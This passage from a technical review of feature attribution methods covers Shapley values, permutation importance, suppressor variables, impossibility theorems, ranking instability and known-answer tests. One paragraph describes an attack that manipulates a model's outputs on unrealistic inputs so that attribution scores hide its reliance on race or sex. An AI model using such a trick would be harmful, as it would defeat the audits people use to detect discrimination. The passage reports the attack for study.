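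Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, tested a practical use of the scores. They trained a logistic regression on data from a lending site to predict which borrowers would default. They then ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and set up to ten of them to their means, one after another. The predicted risk fell much further with the marginal ranking. This result is almost guaranteed for a logistic regression, because setting a feature to its mean changes the log-odds by exactly its marginal Shapley value. But it is still the result that matters to a rejected applicant, who gains nothing by changing a feature that the model ignores.

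The same paper gives an example of conditional filling on real data. A linear model used age, income, blood pressure and waist size to predict death within five years for 25,535 people in a health survey. Body mass index was not an input, but when Chen and colleagues included it in the conditional explanation, it received credit and the other features' scores shrank. The explanation therefore depends partly on which features the user includes.

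### The case for conditional filling

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) starts from models such as $f$ and $g$. When real data satisfy a constraint such as $x_1-x_2=0$, adding any multiple of $x_1-x_2$ to a model leaves its predictions on those data unchanged. The resulting models have different marginal scores but the same conditional scores. Training also doesn't ensure sensible outputs on impossible inputs, so marginal scores may reflect arbitrary behavior on them.

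Marginal scores can conceal bias. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for depending on sex. The new network made the same predictions as the original on 98.5% of the data, but its average marginal score for sex over the dataset was zero. The two networks' conditional scores were similar. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) describes an attack that hides a model's reliance on a sensitive feature such as race. The model uses only that feature for real inputs, but the attackers change its behavior on unreal inputs so that the feature's marginal score is zero.

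How serious this is depends on what "relying on sex" means. If it means using the entry for sex, marginal filling is right to give the second network a score of zero, because that network ignores the entry. But *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) explains that ignoring the entry is not enough for demographic parity, a fairness standard that requires predictions to be statistically independent of the attribute. The network can still infer sex from other columns. A conditional score can reveal this, but it can't show whether a model reads the sex column or infers sex from the others.

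Frye and colleagues also tested both kinds of filling on outliers they constructed. Each data point had 20 features, all noisy readings of one hidden value, 0 or 1. In outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. The detector found every outlier, and a correct explanation had to give those five features the five highest scores. Marginal explanations failed this test a quarter of the time with the least noise and two thirds of the time with the most, because marginal filling mixes readings of 0 with readings of 1, which creates new outliers. Conditional explanations failed far less often. The test somewhat favours conditional filling, since it defines the correct answer by how the outliers were made, not by how the detector works.

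If $f$ gives the true probability of a label $y$, then $v_{\text{cond}}(S)$ is the probability of $y$ given only the features in $S$, so conditional scores measure how well the features predict the label. Frye and colleagues checked this with survey data on drug use, in which ten yes-or-no features predict whether a person has taken LSD. They trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of features and averaged the gain in accuracy from adding each feature. The results agreed with the conditional scores of a single model trained on all ten features.

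Scientists usually want to explain the data. Chen and colleagues simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, using real measurements of gene activity from leukaemia patients. They fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional scores recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal scores did, because they also assigned importance to genes that the lasso had dropped. Another solution is to fit an elastic net instead, which spreads its weights over correlated features, so that even its marginal scores are spread across them.

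### Permutation and extrapolation

Permutation importance uses marginal filling, since it shuffles one column and leaves the others in place. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, point out that if a model includes both gender and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women. They argue that the model then has to make predictions far from any data it was trained on. The 2021 revision, with Zhou as a third author, is titled *Unrestricted Permutation Forces Extrapolation*.

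In one simulation, the outcome was a linear function of ten features with known weights. The first five features all had a weight of 1, and the first two had a correlation of 0.9 with each other. Permutation importance for random forests and neural networks ranked these two above the other three, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. The ranking was correct for these models when the features were independent, and for a fitted linear model with or without the correlation. The error occurred only when a flexible model was fitted to correlated features.

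For example, suppose the target is $x_1$ plus a little noise, and $x_2$ is strongly correlated with $x_1$ but irrelevant to the target. Where there are data, a random forest learns that only $x_1$ matters. But it has no data that combine a high $x_1$ with a low $x_2$, so each tree predicts the average from one of the nearest regions with data, and in some trees that region has a low $x_1$. Shuffling $x_2$ creates these missing combinations, which changes the predictions and makes $x_2$ look important. With neural networks, the problem is instead that predictions outside the data vary widely from one trained network to another.

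The forest does respond to $x_2$ in those regions, which is an argument for marginal filling, but that response matters only to someone who expects such inputs.

Hooker and Mentch recommend drawing the shuffled values conditionally, or retraining the model after dropping or shuffling the column. These alternatives gave similar rankings, but they measure something new. For a linear model, they are all approximately proportional to

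$$\beta_j^2\,\operatorname{Var}(X_j\mid\text{the other features})$$

so importance falls as correlation rises, and two exact copies would both score zero. The conditional Shapley value gives copies equal credit only because it also considers cases in which the other copy is missing.

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, analyze a perfect model under squared error. They prove that ordinary permutation importance is zero exactly when the model doesn't depend on the feature. The conditional version equals twice the variance in the model's output that remains, on average, once all the other features are known. To compute it, they convert every feature to a normal scale, which keeps each feature's values within their observed range. They then predict the feature from the others, shuffle the prediction errors and add them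 back to the predictions. The shuffled rows follow the same distribution as the real ones if the converted features are jointly normal, which one would have to check.

### A feature that only cancels noise

A suppressor variable is the reverse of an unused copy. It has no association with the target, but it helps a model cancel noise in another feature. Let the target and the noise each be 1 or $-1$, independently and with equal probability, and let

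$$x_1=\text{target}+\text{noise},\qquad x_2=\text{noise},\qquad f=x_1-x_2$$

The model is always right. Using $x_2$ alone is no better than guessing, and using $x_1$ alone gives at most 75% accuracy, because $x_1$ determines the target when it is 2 or $-2$, but half the time it is 0 and one has to guess. When $x_1=0$, the target and the noise must have opposite signs, so adding $x_2$ determines the target. In causal terms, $x_1$ is a collider, a common effect of two causes, and knowing a collider makes its causes informative about each other. *cc-Shapley* (2026) defines suppressors in this way.

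| Target and noise | $x_1,x_2$ | Marginal Shapley values | Conditional Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,-1$ | $0,-1$ | (0, 1) | (½, ½) |
| $1,1$ | $2,1$ | (2, −1) | (1, 0) |

In the first row, marginal filling gives all the credit to $x_2$, which is unrelated to the target. Conditional filling still gives $x_2$ some credit. Under the formula for linear models, the individual effect of $x_2$ is zero because its weight of $-1$ cancels the effect of 1 that comes through $x_1$, but the Shapley value adds half of a joint effect that exists only because the features are correlated.

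*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the scores for a version of this example with normally distributed noise. Gradients, Integrated Gradients, LIME, permutation importance and both kinds of SHAP value all give the suppressor a nonzero score, and benchmark experiments show similar results. Looking only at the top features doesn't solve the problem, because a suppressor's weight can be more than twice the informative feature's. A few methods do give the suppressor a score of zero. One of them, Pattern, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output, which is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$ in the example above.

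Wilming and colleagues propose that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the target. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) argues that most uses of attribution require this. Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Blood pressure rises with age, so a good model may use age to correct for it. A doctor who sees a high score for age may conclude that age predicts the disease, or reject a good model because it seems to rely on something irrelevant. Similarly, a hiring model may use a protected attribute to remove that attribute's influence from other measurements, and the attribute's high score would look like discrimination. *Feature salience* (2026) makes the same point about images, where a high score for a watermark may mean that the model is using the watermark as a shortcut or subtracting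 it.

The model does, however, depend on $x_2$. In the first row of the table, changing $x_2$ from $-1$ to 1 flips the output from 1 to $-1$, and an engineer who removed the sensor for $x_2$ because of a zero score would lose a quarter of the model's accuracy. Haufe and colleagues accept that a developer who wants to prune unused features needs to know everything the model uses, but they question what "using a feature" means when the output is statistically independent of it, as it is here. This independence is a weak reason for doubt, since it exists only because the model subtracts $x_2$.

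The association criterion can also exclude features that matter in the world. In *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024) describe an exam where doing the homework adds four points and attending a review session adds two. Students who attend the session have usually skipped the homework, so those who attend and those who don't both average 3 points. Attendance therefore has no association with the score, although it helps every student who goes. The criterion would also exclude both inputs of exclusive-or. Wilming and colleagues studied only a linear case and left defining importance for interacting features to future work.

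### Matching the score to the question

If the target in the first example is $x_1$ itself, the unused copy and the suppressor have opposite answers to every question below:

| Question about $x_2$ | Unused copy | Suppressor |
|---|---|---|
| Does changing the entry change the output? | No | Yes |
| Does it predict the target by itself? | Yes | No |
| Does it add information to $x_1$? | No | Yes |
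| Is it enough to determine the output on real data? | Yes | No |

Marginal Shapley values suit the first question, which a programmer looking for a bug or an applicant contesting a decision would ask. The association criterion suits the second, which matters to someone looking for disease markers. The third, whether a variable is worth measuring, requires conditional permutation or retraining without the feature. With two features, the conditional Shapley value averages the answers to the second and third questions, so it can give credit to both the copy and the suppressor. The fourth question requires running the model with only $x_2$ known. Raskutti and colleagues advise against comparing methods in a benchmark unless they are meant to answer the same question.

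None of these scores shows what would happen to the target if someone changed the feature in the world. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) tries to account for how one feature affects another, and separates a feature's direct effect on the prediction from its effect through other features. Using this method requires knowing how the features influence one another.

### Separating dependence from interaction

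Correlations and interactions can both raise or lower a feature's score, and a single score mixes the two effects. König and colleagues separate them with DIP ("disentangling interactions and dependencies"). DIP explains the data rather than a particular model, so it starts from the best possible predictor of the target $Y$. Let $v(S)$ be the variance of $Y$ that the features in $S$ can explain. The leave-one-covariate-out (LOCO) score of feature $j$ is the explained variance lost by dropping $j$ and retraining.

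DIP first finds the best approximation to the predictor of the form $g_j+g_r$, where $g_j$ depends only on feature $j$ and $g_r$ only on the rest. Whatever remains, $h$, is the pure interaction between them. Then

$$\text{LOCO}_j=v(j)+\operatorname{Var}(h)-\text{Dep}$$

$$\text{Dep}=\operatorname{Var}\,\mathbb{E}(g_j\mid X_r)+\operatorname{Var}\,\mathbb{E}(g_r\mid X_j)+2\operatorname{Cov}(g_j,g_r)$$

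The first term of the score is what the feature explains alone, and the second is what only an interaction can explain. The dependence term consists of two variances and a covariance. The variances measure how well each side can predict the other's contribution, and they always lower the score. The covariance raises the score if values that tend to occur together have opposite effects on the target, as homework and the review session do. König and colleagues prove that the decomposition is unique under mild conditions.

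Applied to the examples so far, as shares of the target's variance, DIP gives:

| Feature | Alone | Interaction | Dependence | LOCO score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either of two copies | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| $x_1$ in the suppressor example | ½ | 0 | +½ | 1 |
| $x_2$, the suppressor | 0 | 0 | +½ | ½ |
| Either input of exclusive-or | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The suppressor and the exclusive-or inputs all explain nothing alone, but for different reasons. The share of the variance that each subset of features explains does not always reveal such a difference. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are both normal with mean 0 and variance 1. If they are independent and $Y=X_1+X_2$, either feature alone explains half of the variance of $Y$, and the two together explain all of it. The shares are the same if the features have a correlation of 0.5 and $Y=X_1+X_2+\sqrt6\,X_1X_2$, because the gain from the interaction exactly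 offsets the loss from redundancy. Shapley values and LOCO scores, expressed as shares of the variance, are therefore identical for the two functions.

DIP describes a whole dataset, not single predictions, and its accuracy depends on how well the fitted models approximate the ideal ones. In a test on 6,496 wines, residual sugar had one of the highest LOCO scores for predicting quality, but almost none of that score came from sugar alone. Sugar and density rise together and have opposite effects on quality, so both effects are hidden unless both values are known. Citric acid was one of the best single predictors, but its LOCO score was near zero, mostly because it shares its information with volatile acidity.

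In data on California house prices, DIP scored longitude and latitude highly because of their interaction, while income was a useful predictor alone but largely redundant given the other features. Fumagalli and colleagues found that income alone explained almost nothing, but the two results don't necessarily conflict. Their analysis used marginal filling and measured the variance of the model's predictions, while DIP uses conditional filling and measures how well the features predict the actual prices.

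## What has been proved about the limits of attribution

The examples so far involve particular functions and datasets. Some theorems set limits on whole classes of methods, but each depends on assumptions about the models and on a definition of what an attribution should do.

### Guessing how the output responds

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that SHAP and Integrated Gradients can be no better than random guessing at showing how a model's output responds to small changes in a feature. People use the scores for this purpose. The paper cites a study of eligibility criteria for clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that a criterion had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival.

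The theorem treats reading an attribution as a statistical test. Suppose the null hypothesis is that the output rises when feature $j$ rises slightly, and the alternative is that it falls. Let $\mathcal F_0$ and $\mathcal F_1$ be the sets of models for which these hypotheses hold. The user sees only the scores $a(f)$ at one input and rejects the null hypothesis with probability $h(a(f))$. The test has to work for every model in each set, so its specificity and sensitivity are its worst-case probabilities of being right:

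$$\text{Spec}=\inf_{f\in\mathcal F_0}\bigl(1-h(a(f))\bigr),\qquad \text{Sens}=\inf_{f\in\mathcal F_1}h(a(f))$$

Someone who ignores the scores and rejects with a fixed probability $\tau$ has a specificity of $1-\tau$ and a sensitivity of $\tau$, which add up to 1. The theorem is that no way of reading the scores does better:

$$\text{Spec}+\text{Sens}\le 1$$

The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. Linear means that if a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score its own function would get alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP with marginal filling satisfy both conditions. The theorem also assumes that at least part of the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and that the class of models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest near the input with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks built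 from ReLU units, which compute $\max(0,t)$, are rich enough.

Two models with one feature are enough to show the idea. Let the input be 2 and the baseline 0, and let

$$f_{\text{up}}(t)=\max(0,\,t-1),\qquad f_{\text{down}}(t)=\min(2t,\,3-t)$$

Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. With a single feature, completeness determines the score, which is $f(2)-f(0)=1$ in both cases. But at the input, the first function has a slope of 1 and the second a slope of $-1$. Any rule that infers the slope from the score treats the two models alike, so if it is always right about one, it is always wrong about the other. Models that behave identically near the input can also have different scores. The function $t-1$ equals $f_{\text{up}}$ for every $t$ above 1, but its score is 2.

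The general proof works the same way. Changing a function outside the neighbourhood of the input changes its average over the baseline, which can give the feature any score without affecting the function near the input. Linearity extends this to many features, because one can add up functions of one feature each. Any two local behaviours can therefore come from two models with the same scores $a$. The specificity is at most $1-h(a)$ and the sensitivity at most $h(a)$, so their sum cannot exceed 1.

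This problem is separate from feature interactions and correlations, since the models in the proof have no interactions and the features may be independent. The scores correctly account for the change from the baseline to the input, but they don't give the slope at the input, which the gradient does.

### How often this happens

A worst-case theorem can be proved with just one bad pair of models, so it doesn't show how common such pairs are. Bilodeau and colleagues also analysed a simple family, $f(x)=ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution. If the baseline $X$ averages zero and $X^n$ averages between 0.5 and 1, the score and the slope at $x=1$ have opposite signs for between 25% and 50% of the models. For example, if $n=2$ and the baseline is 0.8 or $-0.8$ with equal probability, the score is $0.36a-1$ and the slope is $2a-1$. The signs differ when $a$ is between 0.5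 and about 2.8, which is the case for 31% of the models.

They then tested trained networks on five tabular datasets (wine, credit approval, chess, bacterial proteins and abalone) and three image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). For each dataset, they trained ten networks with different random seeds and explained 20 test examples. One task was to predict whether raising a feature would increase the output more than lowering it, and the other was to identify the features to which the output was unusually sensitive. They found the right answers by moving one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range.

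SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, every method was near chance.

The first task is partly unfair to SHAP and Integrated Gradients, because it treats a high score as a prediction that raising the feature will raise the output. Even in a linear model, a feature with a positive weight gets a negative score if its value is below the baseline. A user who knows the baseline could correct for this. These negative scores may explain why Integrated Gradients generally did worse with the average as its baseline than with each feature's minimum, since no value lies below the minimum. The objection doesn't apply to the second task, which uses only the size of the score. The image results are also hard to generalise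 from, because each feature was a single pixel and people rarely use a saliency map to ask about one pixel.

The theorem does not rule out every use of the scores. A model is monotone in a feature if raising the feature never lowers the output, or never raises it. Logistic regression is an example. For such a model, the sign of a nonzero Shapley value with a fixed baseline shows the direction of the feature's effect, if it is known whether the feature is above or below its baseline. For SHAP, the theorem covers only marginal filling. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional filling but leave it to future work.

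The theorem also concerns scores at a single input, but in practice scores are often averaged over the data. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) describes the common practice of averaging absolute SHAP values and discarding the features with small averages. In the paper, discarding a feature is safe if any two possible inputs that agree on the remaining features have the same output. If a model has only one feature, an average of exactly zero guarantees this, because the score at each data point is the output minus a constant. With several correlated features and marginal filling, an average of zero doesn't guarantee safety, as the attack that hides a model's use of race shows.

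### Querying the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it. For example, one can test whether a higher income would help a loan applicant by raising the income in the applicant's record and looking at the new output.

This becomes expensive when the question involves many features at once. Suppose the user wants to know whether any combination of changes to $p$ features, each by at most $\delta$, can raise the output by $\varepsilon$ or more. Suppose also that the output can't change faster than $L$ times the largest change in any feature. The test tries $n$ random combinations and gives a positive answer if the output rises in any of them. It never raises a false alarm if no combination can increase the output. According to the paper, its sensitivity is

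$$1-\Bigl(1-\Bigl(\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Bigr)^{p}\Bigr)^{n}$$

The reasoning is that if the output rises by $\varepsilon$ at some point, it must also be raised throughout a region around that point. The term raised to the power $p$ is the chance that one random try lands in that region. For ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark, with $L=1$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, that chance is $0.4^{10}$, so just over 20,000 runs give a sensitivity of 90%.

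The formula underestimates the number of runs needed if the peak is at a corner of the search region. Only half the peak's width then lies inside the region for each feature, so with ten features the chance of hitting it on each try is $0.2^{10}$, and the same sensitivity takes about 22 million runs. For a single feature, even this worst case needs only 11. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the number of runs must grow exponentially with the number of features for any test that works for all such models, although a test designed for a more structured class of models could need fewer runs.

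### Errors over every subset

A requirement closer to how attributions are made is that the scores of any set of features add up to the change in output when that set is removed or added. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) gives bounds on how badly this must fail for networks that add up one contribution per feature, and uses them to motivate a model that scores groups of features instead. At a fixed input, these contributions are a list of numbers, one per feature, so the bounds hold for any single-feature attribution.

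With a baseline of zero, let $x_S$ be the input with only the features in $S$ kept and $x_{\bar S}$ the input with those features removed. The two errors for a set $S$ are

$$\text{Del}(S)=\Bigl|f(x)-f(x_{\bar S})-\sum_{i\in S}a_i\Bigr|,\qquad \text{Ins}(S)=\Bigl|f(x_S)-f(0)-\sum_{i\in S}a_i\Bigr|$$

You and colleagues add up each error over all $2^d$ subsets and look for the scores with the smallest total.

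The first example concerns deletion from a product of $d$ features that all equal 1. Removing any nonempty set of features lowers the output by 1, so the scores in each such set should sum to 1. With two features, $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_1+a_2$ would all have to be 1, which is impossible. The three absolute errors always total at least 1. The Shapley values (one half each) and the leave-one-out scores (1 each) both reach this minimum, so the total error gives no reason to prefer either.

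For more features, finding the smallest total is a linear program, which means minimising a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. Every linear program has a dual, a second problem whose solutions give lower bounds for the first. The paper proves that this method gives lower bounds for the deletion error of a product and the insertion error of a sum of two overlapping products. These theorems don't give a formula for how the bounds grow, and some solutions of the dual give a bound of zero. The paper estimates the growth by solving the programs numerically for 2 to 20 features and fitting curves to the results.

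For deletion, the fitted total error is multiplied by about 1.94 with each added feature, and You and colleagues conjecture that this exponential growth continues. A short argument proves that the growth is exponential, though not with their exact constants. If $S$ is nonempty and doesn't contain feature $i$, the errors for $S$ and for $S$ with $i$ added sum to at least $|a_i|$, because the two sums of scores differ by $a_i$ but should both be 1. There are $2^{d-1}-1$ such pairs, so if any score is larger than $1/(2d)$ in absolute value, the total error is at least $(2^{d-1}-1)/(2d)$. If no score is that large, no set of scores can sum to more than one half, so every nonempty set has an error of at least one half.

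The total error can grow without the typical error growing, because the number of subsets doubles with each added feature. The fitted minimum is 0.25 per subset with two features and about 0.18 per subset with 20 features (about 185,000 over roughly a million subsets). The result rules out a list that is right for every deletion, but a list could still be roughly right for most deletions.

Insertion is easier for a product, because the output stays at zero until every feature is present. A list of zeros is therefore wrong only for the full set, where the error is 1. For the sum of two products, You and colleagues divide the features into three equal blocks, with the first product using blocks one and two and the second using blocks two and three. The fitted minimum error grows by a factor of about 1.22 per feature, though this curve fits less well than the one for deletion. With 18 features,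 a list of zeros has a total error of only 128 over 262,144 subsets, even though it assigns no importance to features that completely determine the output. A list can therefore have a low average insertion error without being informative.

You et al. say that correlated features cause these errors, but the proofs don't involve a data distribution. The errors come from interactions between features, and scoring each product as one group removes them entirely. High-order products are also an extreme case. Individual and pair effects dominated the tabular models that Ferrere et al. examined, so bounds for products of 20 features may not matter much for such models.

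### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

The results above concern a single trained model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, compare the models that result from training repeatedly on correlated features. They use global importance scores, such as the average absolute SHAP value, and want a ranking with three properties:

- It is faithful if it places one feature above another whenever the model's scores do.
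- It is stable if it is the same for every model that training might produce.
- It is complete if it orders every pair of features without ties. This is unrelated to the completeness of scores that sum to a total.

The key assumption, called the Rashomon property, is that for any two features in a correlated group, one possible model scores the first higher and another scores the second higher. Under this assumption, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A complete ranking must put one feature above the other, say $j$ above $k$, and a stable ranking must keep that order for every model. But some model scores $k$ above $j$, so the ranking is not faithful to that model.

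The proof is valid but adds little to its assumption, the Rashomon property. If the right order of two features differs between models, no fixed order is right for all of them. The more important question is when the property holds, and the best argument for it is symmetry. If two features play interchangeable roles in the data, swapping their roles in a trained model gives an equally accurate model with the two scores swapped. A random training procedure that treats the features alike is then equally likely to produce either order, apart from ties.

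Correlation alone doesn't make features interchangeable in this way. In a breast cancer dataset, two measures of tumour size, "worst perimeter" and "worst area", had a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance. Their order had a flip rate of 48% over 50 models, close to the 50% expected from random ordering. Another pair had a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, and a flip rate of 2%. In data from Lending Club, a lender, three pairs with correlations between 0.50 and 0.86 never changed order. It is unclear how large a difference in importance is needed to keep the order stable. At a correlation of 0.9, when the true effects differed by 0.2, one simulation in the paper gave a flip rate of 48% and another gave zero.

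Training must also involve some randomness. XGBoost, a program for boosted decision trees, produced the same ranking with every seed when it used all the rows and columns for each tree. But changing the training data, which happens whenever someone updates a model, has much the same effect as changing the seed.

To see how common the problem is, Caraker and colleagues trained 20 XGBoost models on each of 77 public datasets. They counted a dataset as unstable if any pair of features with a correlation above 0.5 had a flip rate above 10%. They found 52 unstable datasets (68%). The share was 35% among datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% among the rest. Datasets with many features have more chances to count as unstable because one pair is enough, and both features in that pair may hardly matter. The survey shows that some part of a ranking often changes, but not that the most important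 feature usually does.

Neural networks were less stable than boosted trees on the breast cancer data: 87% of all pairs were above the 10% threshold for neural networks, compared with 37% for boosted trees. To check whether random sampling in Kernel SHAP caused this, Caraker and colleagues explained one fixed network 20 times. Only 11% of pairs were unstable, so most of the instability came from differences between the networks.

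### What the computer-checked proof covers

The paper formalises its results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The formalisation contains 305 theorems and lemmas and 16 axioms, statements assumed without proof. The main theorem uses none of these axioms and assumes only the Rashomon property. Translating the work into Lean also exposed two contradictions in the original axioms. One of these axioms stated that in every collection of models, each feature in a correlated group has the leading role equally often, which is false for a collection of identical models.

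The check guarantees that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but the assumptions may still describe real models badly. For example, Caraker and colleagues assume a formula for how often boosted trees split on each of several features with a correlation of $\rho$. From this, they derive that the dominant feature is overweighted by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

At a correlation of 0.9, the factor should be 5.26. The measured ratio of splits ranged from 1.3 to 2.5, depending on tree depth. The paper gives a corrected formula for very shallow trees and recommends treating all such figures as orders of magnitude.

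The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues limits what users can learn from attribution methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. The paper also wrongly describes this theorem as a proof that the two properties cannot coexist, when SHAP has both.

### Averaging over models

The proposed remedy, DASH, does not rank every pair of features. It trains $M$ models with different seeds and averages each feature's importance over them. If the models are independent, averaging divides the variance of the scores by $M$, which makes consistent differences between features easier to detect. Interchangeable features should have the same average as $M$ grows, and DASH reports them as tied. With a limited number of models, their averages will almost never be exactly equal, so a statistical test is needed to identify differences too small to count.

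In simulated data with a correlation of 0.9, averaging 25 models reduced the flip rate within correlated groups from 18.7% to 3.7%. Closely matched features need more models. If $\Delta$ is the true difference between two features' average scores and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that difference between models, keeping the error rate below 5% requires about

$$M\ge 2.71\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}$$

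For the two measures of tumour size, $\Delta/\sigma$ is about 0.15, so the formula gives 120 models. The observed flip rate was 45% with either one or ten models, 30% with 25 and zero with 50. The rate may have been zero with 50 only because there were 50 models in total, so every average used the same ones.

An averaged ranking also describes what a training procedure tends to produce, not what a single model does. This is useful to a scientist looking for predictors that will still matter after retraining. But an engineer debugging a deployed model needs to know what that model does, so the ranking should change when the model changes. Caraker and colleagues accept this distinction and, for cases like the engineer's, suggest reporting the single model's scores with a warning about instability.

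The two aims can conflict when a lender has to explain a rejection. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated kinds of income and trained 25 models. For 43% of the 6,602 rejected applicants, the main reason for rejection depended on which model the lender used. DASH gave every applicant a stable main reason, but a lender decides with one model, and the averaged reason may not be the one that mattered most in that model.

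## Tests on data and models with known answers

Known-answer tests measure how well attribution methods do on particular models. The experimenter builds data or a model in which certain features must matter, computes attributions, and checks whether those features get the highest scores.

Researchers can plant the answer in the data by making only certain features informative about the label and then training a model as usual, but the model may not use those features as intended. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on images in which both the central objects and the edge objects were supposed to matter. The network reached 100% training accuracy with the edge objects alone. A correct attribution for this network gives the central objects no credit, so it disagrees with the planted answer. Researchers can instead set the model's weights by hand, which removes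 any doubt about what the model uses, but the result may not resemble a trained model.

### Interacting genes in random forests

Orlenko and Moore (2021), in *A comparison of methods for interpreting random forest models of genetic association*, planted interactions in simulated genetic data. In each dataset, a formula determines whether a person has a disease from up to five genetic variants, each coded 0, 1 or 2. A program evolved the formulas by random change and selection, and kept those in which two or three variants reveal much more about the disease jointly than separately. For variants $X$ and $Y$ and disease status $Z$, it maximised the information gain

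$$IG=I(X,Y;Z)-I(X;Z)-I(Y;Z)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Exclusive-or with two fair inputs has an information gain of one bit, the most a yes-or-no outcome allows, because neither input reveals anything alone.

Orlenko and Moore used random forests on eight settings with 100 simulated datasets each, and the forests were at or near 100% accuracy on most of them. They compared permutation importance, average SHAP values and the forest's built-in score, which adds up how much the splits on each feature improve the separation of the classes. The table gives the percentage of datasets in which each score ranked the correct variant first.

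| Samples | Interaction | Share with disease | Permutation | SHAP | Built-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Two-way | 25% | 70 | 71 | 41 |
| 1,000 | Two-way | 50% | 91 | 82 | 42 |
| 1,000 | Three-way | 25% | 80 | 57 | 38 |
| 1,000 | Three-way | 50% | 79 | 68 | 18 |
| 10,000 | Two-way | 25% | 79 | 73 | 36 |
| 10,000 | Two-way | 50% | 83 | 75 | 39 |
| 10,000 | Three-way | 25% | 89 | 68 | 42 |
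| 10,000 | Three-way | 50% | 86 | 76 | 19 |

Permutation importance did best in all but one setting, but the method used to find the true ranks favoured it. Orlenko and Moore shuffled one variant at a time, ran the generating formula again and counted how many outcomes changed, which is permutation importance applied to the formula. Since the forests reproduced the formulas almost perfectly, permutation importance estimated nearly the same quantity that determined the true ranks, while the other two scores estimated something else.

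Many of the errors were also small. In the second row of the table, the built-in score got first place right in 42% of datasets, second place in 42% and third place in 82%. A score that usually found the interacting pair but ordered its two members by chance would give figures like these. The top two variants in the two-way datasets had effects of similar size, so a wrong first place often means only that the score swapped two nearly equal variants.

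Orlenko and Moore also tried to find the strongest interaction by shuffling two or three variants together. This worked less well than shuffling one at a time and taking the top two or three, because shuffling one member of a group already destroys the group's joint effect. For example, in $3bc+de$, with all features at 1 and a baseline of 0, removing $b$ and $c$ lowers the output by 3, but removing $b$ and $d$, which belong to different interactions, lowers it by 4.

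They then applied the three scores to real data on Alzheimer's disease and glaucoma, using variants that earlier analyses had picked out for signs of interaction. In both datasets, all three scores ranked the variant with the largest individual effect first. For Alzheimer's, this was a variant of the APOE gene, a known risk factor. The scores disagreed about second and third place. Permutation importance ranked the pair with the strongest interaction there, SHAP ranked the pair with the second strongest, and the built-in score ranked two variants with no strong interaction between them. The choice of score could therefore affect which genes a laboratory studies next. These results don't show which score is right, because the correct ranking is unknown and the forests had balanced accuracies of only 62.6% and 60%.

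### Suppressors planted in images

In theory, many methods give credit to suppressor variables. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2023), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, measured how much this matters in trained models. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images, each 8 by 8 pixels, from the formula

$$x=\lambda_1\,a\,y+\lambda_2\,d\,\rho+\lambda_3\,\eta$$

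Here $y$ is the class (1 or $-1$), $\rho$ is a random number unrelated to the class, $\eta$ is noise and the $\lambda$s set the strength of each part. The signal pattern $a$ occupies the upper left and lower left of the image, and the distractor pattern $d$ occupies the upper left and upper right. The upper right therefore contains no information about the class, but a model can use it to subtract the distractor from the upper left.

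Wilming and colleagues scored each attribution by the probability that a random signal pixel ranks above a random pixel outside the signal, so guessing gives 0.5. LIME and two permutation scores levelled off at about 0.6, even when the classifier was almost perfect. SHAP and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) did moderately well. LRP passes the output back through a network and divides it among the inputs to each layer. The permutation scores and LRP attributed much more to the upper right than to the lower left, where the signal appears without the distractor. Pattern and some related methods came close to a perfect score.

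As in the genetic study, the best method, Pattern, uses nearly the same definition as the answer key. The key marks pixels associated with the class, and Pattern scores pixels by their covariance with the output of a good linear model. PatternNet, which extends Pattern to neural networks, also did very well on single images. But its maps for those images looked like its average map over the whole dataset and barely resembled the images they were supposed to explain. A method can therefore score this well by describing the training data in general.

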